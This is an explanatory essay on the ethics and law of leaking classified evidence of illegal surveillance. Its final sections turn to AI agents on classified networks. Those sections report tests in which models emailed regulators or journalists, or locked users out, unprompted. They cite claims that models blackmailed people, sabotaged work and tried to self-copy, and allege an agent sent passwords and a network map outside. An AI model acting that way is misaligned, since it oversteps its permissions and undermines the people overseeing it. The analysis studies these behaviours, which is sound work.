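The philosopher Eric Boot weighs disclosures by the public interest, which he defines as the conditions everyone needs to pursue their own plans, including physical security, basic rights and the rule of law. Security is usually more fundamental than privacy, so if a leak would harm security about as much as it helped privacy, the secret should stay secret. A small harm to security and a large gain for privacy would favour disclosure.

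Sagar doubts that anyone can put security and accountability on a common scale. Boot answers that judges already make similar judgements, such as when they weigh free speech against the harm of hateful speech. Boot's ranking helps most when one side clearly outweighs the other, and two careful people could still disagree when applying it to a close case.

### Can one employee judge the harm?

The analyst may not know what else a leak would expose, such as an informant whom the same equipment protects. Boot discusses a version of this objection that draws on the philosopher David Estlund. In this version, if an institution has a serious process for deciding what is right, its decision is better evidence than one employee's opinion. Boot replies that some wrongs are obvious, and that employees often speak up because officials bypassed the process.

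This answers the doubt about whether she can recognize a crime. It is a much weaker answer to the doubt about harm, because evidence of even an obvious crime can be in the same file as a secret whose release would get someone killed. An employee can guard only against the dangers she knows about, so Delmas is too optimistic in thinking that the risk from misguided leakers is "next to null" if they try lawful routes and take care to limit harm.

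The risk of a mistaken leak grows with the number of people who share a secret. Suppose 100 people know of a programme whose exposure would do more harm than good, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite and leaking it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Real colleagues share training and talk to each other, which would lower the figure, but the decision still tends to fall to whoever is most confident that disclosure is right. Requiring an employee to report internally first helps, because someone else then looks at her evidence.

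Benkler sees the same unpredictability as an advantage. He compares leaks to an electric fuse and to surprise inspections. Officials cannot predict who will leak for reasons of conscience, so they have to assume that the press might report any serious abuse. He and the critics can both be right, because the uncertainty that deters officials from wrongdoing also endangers secrets worth keeping.

Experienced journalists can reduce the danger. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave reporters a large cache of documents in 2013, and Delmas praises their careful editing. An editor without a clearance knows less about the programme than the analyst does, but can ask the agency before publication which details would hurt someone.

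The harm done by past disclosures is hard to assess, because officials have reason to exaggerate it and some real harm would itself be secret. Delmas notes that officials said the Pentagon Papers endangered troops in Vietnam, and that no evidence has confirmed this. In Manning's case, prosecutors told a closed court that the leaked cables identified people who had spoken to US diplomats in confidence, but nobody published how many were at risk.

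### Who gave her the authority?

Sagar argues that a leaker makes a decision about national security that belongs to people whom citizens have endorsed, directly or indirectly. Voters did not choose the analyst, so even if she judged the harm perfectly, she would be taking a larger say in public affairs than other citizens have.

The usual reply is that voters cannot endorse a programme they have never heard of. Benkler supports this argument with the history of the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The secret surveillance court began approving the collection in May 2006 and apparently did not consider whether it was constitutional until August 2013, after Snowden's leaks. In 2009 one of the court's judges wrote that the NSA had "so frequently and systematically violated" the privacy rules that they had never worked properly. Two senators on the intelligence committee could only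 hint at their objections. Within six months of the leaks, members of Congress had introduced 19 reform bills.

Benkler concludes that only publicity produced the reform. The timing is strong evidence that publicity mattered, but the judge's criticism shows that secret oversight could at least detect violations. Two federal judges also later disagreed about whether the programme was lawful. Snowden revealed something the public wanted to debate, which justifies disclosure less strongly than a proven crime would.

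### When has a channel failed?

The channel has clearly failed if the analyst's complaint never reached anyone who could act, or if officials read it and did nothing. If both intelligence committees studied her evidence and concluded that the interception was lawful, she has lost the argument, but it is far less clear that oversight has failed.

Critics of secret oversight would question the committees' approval. CIA's *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of Sagar's book in the agency's journal, reports his argument that Congress relies on the executive for its information, and that members who receive secret briefings cannot lawfully reveal what they hear or investigate it in public. Bellaby (2017), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, argues that extending secrecy to overseers "only creates another layer of unobserved actors". These are good reasons to give secret approval less weight, but not to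 give it none. Otherwise every secret programme would count as a failure of oversight, and the premise that channels had failed would not distinguish one programme from another.

Writers also disagree about whether an employee may skip a channel she expects to fail. Delmas excuses Snowden for not going up the chain of command, because other NSA employees had tried lawful routes before him and suffered for it. Thomas Drake's prosecution supports a fear of retaliation. His case is weaker evidence that a complaint would achieve nothing, because the inspector general investigated the project that he and others had complained about and found it inefficient.

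Manning told a superior that Iraqi police had detained 15 people for printing political leaflets, and the superior told her to drop it. Delmas treats her attempt to report this as a sign of good faith. But the attempt concerned one incident, which is a weak justification for releasing hundreds of thousands of documents on other subjects.

### How far she may go, and whether the law should excuse her

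Sagar's conditions for a justified leak, as Lawfare quotes them, include clear and convincing evidence, no disproportionate threat to public safety, and a disclosure as limited in scope and scale as possible. The leaker must also normally act publicly. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics*, Sagar wants leakers to use "the least drastic means" and to reveal their identity, so the public can examine their motives. He sympathizes with Snowden and Manning but thinks they did the country great harm.

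*The Public Interest Defense* and other reform proposals would change the criminal law, but Sagar would keep every unauthorized disclosure illegal because no official can be certain which leaks will serve the public. In *Live and Let Leak*, Shafer (2014) replies that Sagar overestimates the damage leaks do and sets conditions too restrictive to be practical. The clearest example is the condition that the analyst give their name, which would help readers judge the analyst's reliability but would also let prosecutors know whom to charge.

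Boot and Benkler care less about motive than Sagar does. A resentful employee can expose a real crime. Boot still requires that the leaker believed she was serving the public, which excludes someone who happens to reveal wrongdoing while showing off a secret document to friends.

Benkler and Boot both want a criminal defence for people who leak classified information. Under Benkler's version, leaking would stay risky because the analyst would have to prove that she reasonably believed the disclosure exposed serious wrongdoing, took reasonable steps to limit harm, and used a channel likely to reach the public. Boot would deny the defence to anyone who did not reasonably believe that disclosure served the public interest. If the analyst met that condition but had skipped official routes or been careless about harm, she would probably get a lighter sentence rather than an acquittal.

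Benkler's requirement about channels can conflict with using the least drastic means. It might be enough for the analyst to privately tell her own representative, who does not sit on an intelligence committee. But she would have no defence for doing that, though she might have one for telling a newspaper.

Prosecutors' restraint may not protect the analyst, although some people think it makes a formal defence unnecessary. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), US law professor David Pozen studied why the government condemns leaks but seldom prosecutes them. Benkler draws on Pozen's explanation that officials themselves use leaks to influence public opinion. If prosecutors charged most leakers, readers would take the remaining leaks for official statements and trust them less. Leakers are also hard to identify, so low numbers of prosecutions do not prove that officials want the leaks. But if Pozen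 is even partly right, restraint will mostly protect leaks that officials find useful, which would not include the analyst's.

Benkler tested his proposal on 22 past cases, from the Second World War to Snowden, and found that it mostly matched their outcomes. This is modest support, because he both designed the test and judged the cases.

### Britain and Australia: official routes only

Section 1 of Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for current or former intelligence officers to disclose information about security or intelligence without lawful authority. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the disclosure caused damage. David Shayler, a former officer of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, was charged under sections 1 and 4 after a newspaper published his disclosures in August 1997.

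In *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that these sections contain no public-interest defence and that human rights law does not require one. The judges thought the ban proportionate because it was not absolute. An officer could report wrongdoing to certain officials, including the police and ministers, and could ask for permission to tell someone else. If the agency refused, he could ask a court to review the refusal. If the court upheld the refusal, he had to accept it. A jury convicted Shayler on 4 November 2002, according to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's *Practice and Procedure*.

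The ruling depends on the official routes working. Shayler had not asked for permission, so the judges did not have to decide what happens when an officer asks and gets no answer. They would probably have told such an officer to go to court rather than the press. The surveillance analyst does not have even that option, because the US urgent-concern statutes bar judges from reviewing what officials do with her complaint.

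Parliament later added a route that suits her case. Section 237 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a person give information to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees interception, for the commissioner's work. The disclosure does not breach a duty of confidence or most other legal restrictions, and she would not need her agency's permission.

In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner to investigate complaints of wrongdoing. To use the defence, defendants would have to prove that it was in the public interest for the recipient to know the information, and that the manner of disclosure was also in the public interest. Because the test depends partly on who receives the information, it could cover a private disclosure to a legislator. The National Security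 Act 2023 replaced Britain's older espionage laws but left the 1989 act in place without the proposed defence.

Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 lets public officials go outside the government in some circumstances, for example when an internal investigation was inadequate. But a public disclosure may not include intelligence information, which covers material that comes from an intelligence agency or could reveal its sources and methods. If an analyst complained to her agency and to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security and both ignored her, the act still would not protect her for giving such information to a reporter.

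David McBride was an army lawyer whose documents became the basis of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's 2017 reports on alleged war crimes in Afghanistan. He gave up a claim for protection under the whistleblower law after the government moved to keep evidence out of court on national-security grounds. He then argued that his military oath gave him a duty to act in the public interest. Riotact (2023) reports that the trial judge rejected this argument, ruling that no part of McBride's role let him serve the public interest by disobeying a lawful order.

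McBride pleaded guilty to three charges over 235 documents, most of them secret or confidential to the cabinet, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Urgent law reform needed as former army lawyer and whistleblower loses appeal*. He was sentenced to five years and eight months in prison. Arab News' *Australia whistleblower who exposed war crime allegations loses bid* reports that the appeal judges said his oath required him to perform his duties "according to the law". In *McBride v The King* (2025), five judges of the High Court of Australia found insufficient reason to doubt the appeal decision and refused to hear a further appeal. His earliest possible release was in August 2026, according to AAP's *Failed appeal marks end of the line for whistleblower*.

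### Canada: a defence with two compulsory stops

Canadian criminal law has a defence that takes failed channels into account. It is in section 15 of the *Security of Information Act* (2019), which Parliament renamed the Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act in 2024. The defence applies to people permanently bound to secrecy who reveal special operational information, which includes intelligence targets and methods.

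The defendant must show that she acted to disclose an offence she reasonably believed someone had committed, was committing or was about to commit while working for the government. Exposing incompetence or a lawful but troubling programme is not enough. The court then weighs the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy. It considers how serious the offence was, whether she revealed more than she reasonably needed to, how much harm the disclosure risked, and whether the matter was urgent.

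Before the court can do any weighing, she must normally have reported twice:

1. She takes her concern, with all the relevant information she has, to her deputy head, the senior official who runs her organization. If that is not reasonably practical, she goes to the Deputy Attorney General.
2. If she gets no response within a reasonable time, she takes the same information to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent body, and again waits a reasonable time.

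The act waives these steps only if the disclosure is necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm.

If the word "response" is taken literally, a prompt letter saying that officials have found no problem would rule out the defence, however poor their inquiry. *Public Interest Defence*, a plain-language guide from the Office of the Communications Security Establishment Commissioner, a former Canadian watchdog, also describes the next step as open to someone who "does not receive a response". A judge might hold that an empty acknowledgement is not a response, but an employee who relied on that reading would be risking prison.

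### The European test

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, and the European Court of Human Rights has developed a test for employees who reveal confidential information. It comes from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, who ran the press office of Moldova's chief prosecutor, gave a newspaper letters suggesting that a politician had interfered in a criminal case. He lost his job, and the court found a violation of Article 10. It considered six things:

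- whether he had another effective way to report the matter
- how much the public had to gain from the information
- whether the information was authentic
- how much damage the disclosure did
- whether he acted in good faith
- how severely the state punished him

No single answer decides the case. The court refined the test in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), which concerned an accounting firm employee who had given tax documents to a journalist. It accepted that the public can have an interest in learning about conduct that is lawful but open to serious criticism.

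*Bucur et Toma c. Roumanie* (2013) comes closest to the analyst's situation. Constantin Bucur worked in the telephone surveillance department of Romania's intelligence service and noticed signs of illegal interception, including phone taps registered without a stated reason. He raised this with colleagues and his superior, who rebuked him. He then went to a member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw the service, who advised him to go public. In May 1996 he held a press conference and released recordings of calls by journalists and politicians. A Romanian court gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

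The European Court found that Romania had violated his freedom of expression. It did not believe further complaints to his superiors would have achieved anything, and it doubted the committee would have been effective. The Romanian courts had also declined to examine whether the secrecy was justified. APADOR-CH, a Romanian rights group that supported the case, lists other violations, including a violation of the right to a fair trial.

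*Bucur* and *Shayler* are easier to reconcile than their different outcomes suggest. In *Shayler*, the British judges believed that official routes were available, while in *Bucur*, the European judges looked at what had happened when someone tried Romania's. A British officer who had exhausted every other route could make a fairly strong argument from *Bucur*, but he would have to explain why he had not gone to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

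The court ruled in Bucur's favor more than 16 years after his press conference. In 2016, the body that supervises compliance with the court's judgments was still asking Romania for further reform, according to the European Implementation Network's *Government surveillance in Romania*.

### The Tshwane Principles

In 2013 a group of civil-society organizations and academic centres completed the Tshwane Principles, a set of standards on national security and access to information named after the South African municipality where they met. The principles do not bind governments. Benkler drew on them for his list of abuses serious enough to make a leak presumptively reasonable.

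The principles would protect a public disclosure of wrongdoing if the employee had already reported substantially the same information and the responsible body failed to investigate effectively, or gave her no reasonable outcome within a reasonable time set by law. She could go public without reporting first if no suitable body existed, if reporting created a significant risk of retaliation or of evidence being destroyed, or if there was a serious and imminent danger to life, health or the environment. She would still have to reveal no more than reasonably necessary and reasonably believe that the benefit outweighed the harm. The principles also recommend a separate criminal defence, based on the balance of public interests, for people who do not meet these conditions.

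This solves the Canadian problem with bad replies, because it depends on whether the inquiry was effective. It also leaves more to the employee's judgement. Almost anyone who reports a powerful agency could point to a risk of retaliation, so a court would have to decide how much evidence of that risk to require.

### The analyst's case under each test

Suppose the analyst tells a reporter that the agency has intercepted calls without the required court orders, that she found 31 violations in 40 recordings, and that managers ignored a lawyer's objection. She leaves out the programme's name, technique and targets. For the foreign tests, assume she works for an equivalent agency under each system.

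| What happened before she called the reporter | Canada | European Court | Tshwane Principles | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reported to the agency head and an independent reviewer, and neither replied | Defence available if the public interest favours disclosure | Probably protected | Protected | No defence |
| Both replied promptly, but neither investigated properly | Defence doubtful | Probably protected | Protected | No defence |
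| She reported to nobody because she reasonably feared that managers would destroy the evidence | No defence | Possibly protected | Protected | No defence |
| She reported a lawful programme that she thought the public should debate, and nobody replied | No defence | Possibly protected | Perhaps, under the separate defence | No defence |

Her complaint to an inspector general would not be enough in Canada. She would have to go to the head of the agency, who may have approved the programme, and hand over everything relevant. If she then heard nothing from either the agency head or the review agency, her case for wider disclosure would be strong, because intercepting private calls without authority is a crime there, she has checked recordings, and she has withheld the technique.

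Under the European test, the 40 recordings would help show that her information was authentic, and *Bucur* treats illegal interception as a matter of great public interest. Her weakest point would be timing. If an inspector general was interviewing witnesses and making progress, the court could find that six months was too short a wait and that she still had an effective alternative.

The last column of the table does not change, because a US court would not consider how long she had waited or how carefully she had edited her account. Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, was sentenced to 45 months in prison for giving a reporter classified information about the US drone programme. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* calls it "morally indefensible" to imprison such sources without considering what their disclosures were worth to the public. A legal defence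 for such disclosures would not guarantee acquittal, but it would make a court consider whether the official channels had worked.

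## AI agents on classified systems: deployments, tests and developers' rules

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, can come across evidence of a crime much as the analyst did. The Defense Department now puts commercial models on classified networks, so this could happen inside a secret programme. There appears to be no public case of an agent reporting illegality from such a network. The evidence about what an agent would do comes from tests in simulated workplaces and from the rules developers write for their models.

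### Which models are on classified networks

In May 2026 the US Defense Department, also called the Department of War, announced agreements to deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 systems hold information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) described as a semi-official term, generally refers to more highly classified systems. When the department made the announcement, some companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details.

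The department described the purposes broadly as combining data, understanding a situation and helping people make decisions. There is more detail about Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* lists Claude's reported uses as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

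The department's largest usage figures are for GenAI.mil, its general platform. By May, more than 1.3 million people had used it and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. The number of users later passed 1.7 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. But the platform's versions of ChatGPT and Grok are approved only for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified information, so these figures are poor evidence of how many agents handle classified information.

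The May announcement does not specify what an agent on a classified network may open, change or send. These permissions matter more for reporting than the classification level does. A model that can only summarize documents its user supplies can report wrongdoing only to that user, while a model with an email tool could contact an inspector general, or a colleague without access to the compartment.

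IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* summarizes a WIRED investigation published in October 2026. According to WIRED, a contractor connected a personal coding agent to an unclassified network that several intelligence agencies used. The agent had administrative access for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. If WIRED is right, an agent with broad permissions can expose a government network even when it isn't responding to wrongdoing.

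AI may also start to influence what is classified. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the Pentagon plans a small trial of automated classification within six months of its October memo. If the trial succeeds, the system would become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said it could reduce human error but might also misclassify information faster. If the system is adopted, a person or an agent writing an unclassified summary of wrongdoing could depend on automated decisions about which facts are safe to include.

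Congress may know little more than the public about these deployments. On 2 July, Senator Warren's office raised concerns in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) about misuse of the tools and what the department tells Congress and the public about their use.

### OpenAI's agreement with the department

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War for classified work and published extracts the next day. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, or be used for unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information.

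OpenAI says it has safeguards beyond the contract. It provides its models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software, including classifiers meant to detect prohibited uses. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". The company says these safeguards let it independently verify that the department respects its limits.

That claim is hard to assess because "in the loop" could mean anything from approving each sensitive task to reading a monthly report. An OpenAI engineer with a clearance might still lack access to a surveillance programme's compartment. If she had access and found evidence of illegal interception, she could take it to a cleared inspector general, as the analyst could. OpenAI's account mentions only one remedy for a breach, terminating the contract, and contains no procedure for telling an inspector general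 or Congress what the company has seen.

On 2 March OpenAI added a clause barring the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Under those terms, an OpenAI model could not have worked on the analyst's programme. In its May announcement, the department listed intelligence among the purposes of its agreements with the eight companies, but did not say whether OpenAI's terms had changed.

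OpenAI also says that the contract will keep applying today's surveillance and weapons rules even if the government later loosens them. The published extracts support this claim better for weapons, because they cite a particular edition of the department's weapons directive. They cite the surveillance laws only by name, so a lawyer for the department could argue that the contract means those laws as later amended.

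### Anthropic's dispute and the cost of refusing

Anthropic wanted its contract with the Defense Department to exclude the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the talks collapsed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

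The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by a vote of 2 to 1, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

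The appeals court's reasoning bears on what an AI agent should do about illegality. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found that fear reasonable. The statute did not require the court to find that Anthropic intended harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

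These accounts contain no evidence that Claude refused because it had detected a crime. But a developer could reasonably conclude that it may lose government work even if its model only refuses openly, and that it would lose more if the model contacted outsiders. The ruling therefore gives companies a commercial reason to train models to carry on with a task.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

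The department had planned to move its classified work from Anthropic's models to others by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. It is unclear whether it finished. On 20 November, a CNBC interviewer asked Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, whether it still used Claude. His reply, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," did not rule out other uses, according to the wording quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

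### Tests in which models contacted outsiders

The best-known account of a model reporting apparent wrongdoing is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card, a safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers placed Opus 4 in simulated workplaces where its users were doing something seriously wrong, and gave it a command line through which it could send email. When its system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) told it to take initiative, Opus 4 frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement.

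In one example, the model worked for a fictional pharmaceutical company and had instructions to act boldly in service of its values and follow its conscience. It found evidence of fraud in a clinical trial and emailed federal regulators without asking anyone. Anthropic saw similar but milder behaviour with subtler prompts. The company did not publish a rate, so "frequently" could mean a wide range of rates. It warned that such reports could be misguided when a model has incomplete or misleading information, and advised deployers to be careful with prompts that invite bold action.

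Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied the behaviour more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*. They gave models from several developers ordinary work tasks, with tools such as email and a file system, in staged settings that contained evidence of misconduct. Reporting varied widely between model families. Agents reported much more often when the system prompt encouraged them to act morally. They reported less often when the task was more complex, and when more tools and a detailed workflow gave them obvious alternatives to reporting.

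These results use a broad definition of whistleblowing. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as covering any attempt to send information beyond the conversation "without explicit user instruction or confirmation". The recipient can be an internal compliance team or a newspaper. Saving incriminating correspondence to an unapproved location also counts.

Suppose a model tries to report wrongdoing in 20 of 100 runs. It messages the compliance office in 12, saves a file in five and emails reporters in three. Its whistleblowing rate is 20 per cent, but it contacts the press in 3 per cent of runs. On a classified network, the messages to the compliance office might be lawful, depending on who reads them. An agency choosing a model would need separate counts for each kind of recipient.

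### From a simulated office to a classified network

These tests show that some models can recognize apparent misconduct, find someone to tell and send a message without being asked. They also give evidence about how prompts affect reporting. If an instruction to act morally raises the rate of reporting, a deployer can change an agent's behaviour with one sentence, perhaps unintentionally.

The tests are much weaker evidence of how often an agent would leak classified information. The Pentagon's main classified networks are isolated from outside networks, so an agent there could not email a newspaper directly. A more likely mistake would be sending a compartmented file to someone on the same network who has a clearance but no access to the compartment. A test that counts only messages to the outside world would miss this.

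A staged scenario usually has to make the misconduct fairly clear so that researchers can tell whether the model recognized it. But a real surveillance programme might have a court order or legal opinion in a compartment that the agent cannot open, so the agent could mistake a lawful programme for a crime. It could also wrongly assume that an authorization exists because secret programmes usually have one.

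Models sometimes suspect they are being tested and may then behave differently. Agrawal and colleagues checked for this and found less suspicion than in comparable earlier work, which makes their results more credible. The models on classified networks may also have different training, prompts and safety software from the public versions. Both studies date from 2025 and did not test the models that companies supplied to the department in late 2026, so their rates should not be applied to those models.

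Even a perfectly realistic test could not rule out rare leaks. If an agent leaks in none of 1,000 independent runs, its true leak rate *p* could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, found by solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05. At that rate, 100,000 similar tasks would produce about 300 leaks on average. To lower that figure to one, the agency would need about 300,000 runs without a leak.

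### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to describe and shape Claude's values. Under the January 2026 version, Claude may disagree with an instruction by raising concerns in the conversation, proposing an alternative, asking for further authorization or declining to take part. It may not deceive people, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. Claude can report a certain kind of concern through a designated channel if someone with the authority to allow this has done so.

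For now, Anthropic wants Claude to "basically rule out" reporting to outsiders without authorization. It accepts that such reporting could in principle be justified for severe misconduct, once a model has exhausted other options. But it thinks that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has not set up ways to handle reports that an AI makes on its own. The company concedes that this policy can fall short of what an exemplary human professional would do.

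The worry about judgement is stronger on classified networks, because compartments hide facts that could show a programme is lawful. The lack of institutions matters less there for human employees, who can go to inspectors general and cleared committee staff. But the laws described earlier let employees and contractors file complaints, not AI agents, which are neither.

Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company has said that some specialized models do not fully fit it. The government used a version of Claude called ClaudeGov. An official therefore cannot assume that the constitution describes how a model on a classified network will behave.

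OpenAI reaches a similar result in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. Under the late 2025 editions, a model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec. For example, it must not adopt the goal of enforcing the law or morality, including by whistleblowing. The model can refuse to help with something harmful, and should be open about refusing, but it should not step in to prevent harms outside its task.

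OpenAI's rule is mainly meant to keep models under human control. If a model can add its own goals whenever it thinks they are good, people cannot predict what it will do, and a model with mistaken values could do the same. Anthropic presents its ban as temporary and bases it on the present limits of models and institutions. OpenAI's rule does not depend on those limits, so it would still apply if the only change were that models had better judgement.

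Suppose an agent working for the analyst's agency sorts 40 recordings and finds that 31 are illegal interceptions. Under either company's rules, it may tell its user and refuse to sort any more. This keeps the recordings secret, but the user may be the manager who ordered the interceptions, and can give the job to another model or cut off the agent's access to the recordings.

### Treating AI whistleblowing as an insider risk

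In June 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, published *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo that treats reporting by AI as a security problem. It starts from the government's concept of an insider as someone who has authorized access to important information or systems and does something that can damage national security, intentionally or not.

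The memo argues that AI models now fit this description. Models have access to classified networks, and in tests they have blackmailed people, sabotaged work, tried to copy themselves and reported information without permission. But most government policies on insider risk refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover a model. The memo recommends testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and blocking harmful actions promptly. It also recommends that agencies decide in advance which behaviours should lead to a model losing its access.

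In a footnote, they define AI whistleblowing as a model's attempt to "covertly report information without informing the developer and/or deployer". They say such a report could be a leak if it happened in real use and involved classified or sensitive information. They also acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in a controlled adversarial test may not behave the same way once an agency deploys it.

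Their concern about leaks is sound, but their definition and the one that Agrawal and colleagues use separate cases in ways that do not match the secrecy rules:

| What the agent does | Whistleblowing for Agrawal and colleagues? | Whistleblowing for Pistillo and colleagues? | Unauthorized disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a channel the agency set up to alert a cleared investigator, without asking its user | Yes | No, because the agency authorized the channel | No |
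| Secretly sends evidence to a cleared investigator through a secure system, with no channel set up | Yes | Unclear, because the investigator works for the deployer | Probably not, if the investigator has a need to know |
| Tells its user that it will send a secret file to a reporter, then does so | Yes | Probably not, because it is not covert | Yes |
| Copies a Top Secret passage into a Secret report by mistake | No | No, but the authors would call it a spill | Yes, if an uncleared person receives it |

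An agency that used either definition to decide what to block could stop a lawful report and miss a leak made openly. It would do better to check who received the information, whether the recipient was cleared for it and whether the system was approved.

Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human insiders. An agency can test an AI model thousands of times before giving it access and record everything it does afterwards, which it cannot do with a person. But the threat of prison does not deter a model, and one flaw can affect every copy. The comparison also leaves out the legal protection that human insiders have when they report to an inspector general. Their memo recommends ways to detect and block an agent's unauthorized reports, but no lawful way for an agent with real evidence to report it.

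### A duty to report or a duty to refuse

Slavkovik and colleagues start from nearly the opposite position, arguing that in some contexts an AI agent has a duty to escalate evidence of severe wrongdoing by the organizations that make or deploy it. One of their reasons is that producers know far more about their systems than users do and have little incentive to reveal their own violations.

Slavkovik and colleagues do not want an agent to email whichever authority it chooses, which they call "random snitching". They propose that it follow an authorized sequence, for example from internal compliance to an independent auditor and then a regulator. It could skip the first step in urgent cases. The institution would check the report, conceal the agent's identity and guard against false reports. The proposal resembles Anthropic's exception for designated channels, but it would sometimes require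 an agent to use one, while Anthropic only permits it.

Their proposal is a sketch, and two of its definitions cause problems on classified systems. First, a report counts as whistleblowing only if it breaks a duty of secrecy. A report to a cleared recipient over an approved system breaks no such duty, so the most careful reports would fall outside the protected category. Second, that category covers only reports about the "producer", a term they use both for the company that developed the agent and for the organization that deploys it. In a secret programme these are different bodies. If the Defense Department counts as a user instead, they treat a report about it as an exception to confidentiality, but leave open when that exception should apply.

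In *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break important laws even when the people they act for order them to. They would start with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They warn about "AI henchmen", agents loyal to the people they act for and willing to break the law for them.

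Part of their argument is that an official who wants to run an illegal programme now needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse or object. If obedient agents replace those people, the official no longer needs their cooperation. An agent that refused to sort illegally intercepted calls would preserve some of the protection those people provided, without having to disclose anything. This makes refusal much easier to reconcile with secrecy than reporting is.

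Refusal also carries risks, as the appeals court's ruling on Anthropic illustrates. A model that refuses an order during a military operation because it wrongly judges the order illegal could get people killed. O'Keefe and colleagues could reply that soldiers also have to refuse plainly illegal orders, and that a duty limited to clear violations of important laws would produce fewer mistakes. That reply is more convincing for an order to falsify evidence than for surveillance, where legality may depend on a classified court order.

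The department's contracts and the law-following proposal both make legality the limit on what an agent may do, but they differ over who decides what is legal. Under a contract for "all lawful purposes", the department's lawyers will usually interpret the law first, and a company that disagrees may have to end the contract or sue. A law-following agent would make its own judgement before acting. If it could ask a cleared lawyer outside the programme, it would not have to choose between obeying the manager and relying on its own reading of the law.

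## How an AI agent could report without leaking

An AI agent that refuses to sort illegally intercepted calls keeps the secret, but an inspector general does not learn from the refusal that the calls exist. The evidence still has to reach a cleared recipient, and no US statute yet gives software a way to send it.

### Can an AI agent file a complaint?

Only an "employee" of an intelligence agency or its contractor can use the urgent-concern procedure that DeVine describes. The company that supplies an AI agent may be a contractor, but the agent is not its employee, so on the plain wording the agent cannot use the procedure.

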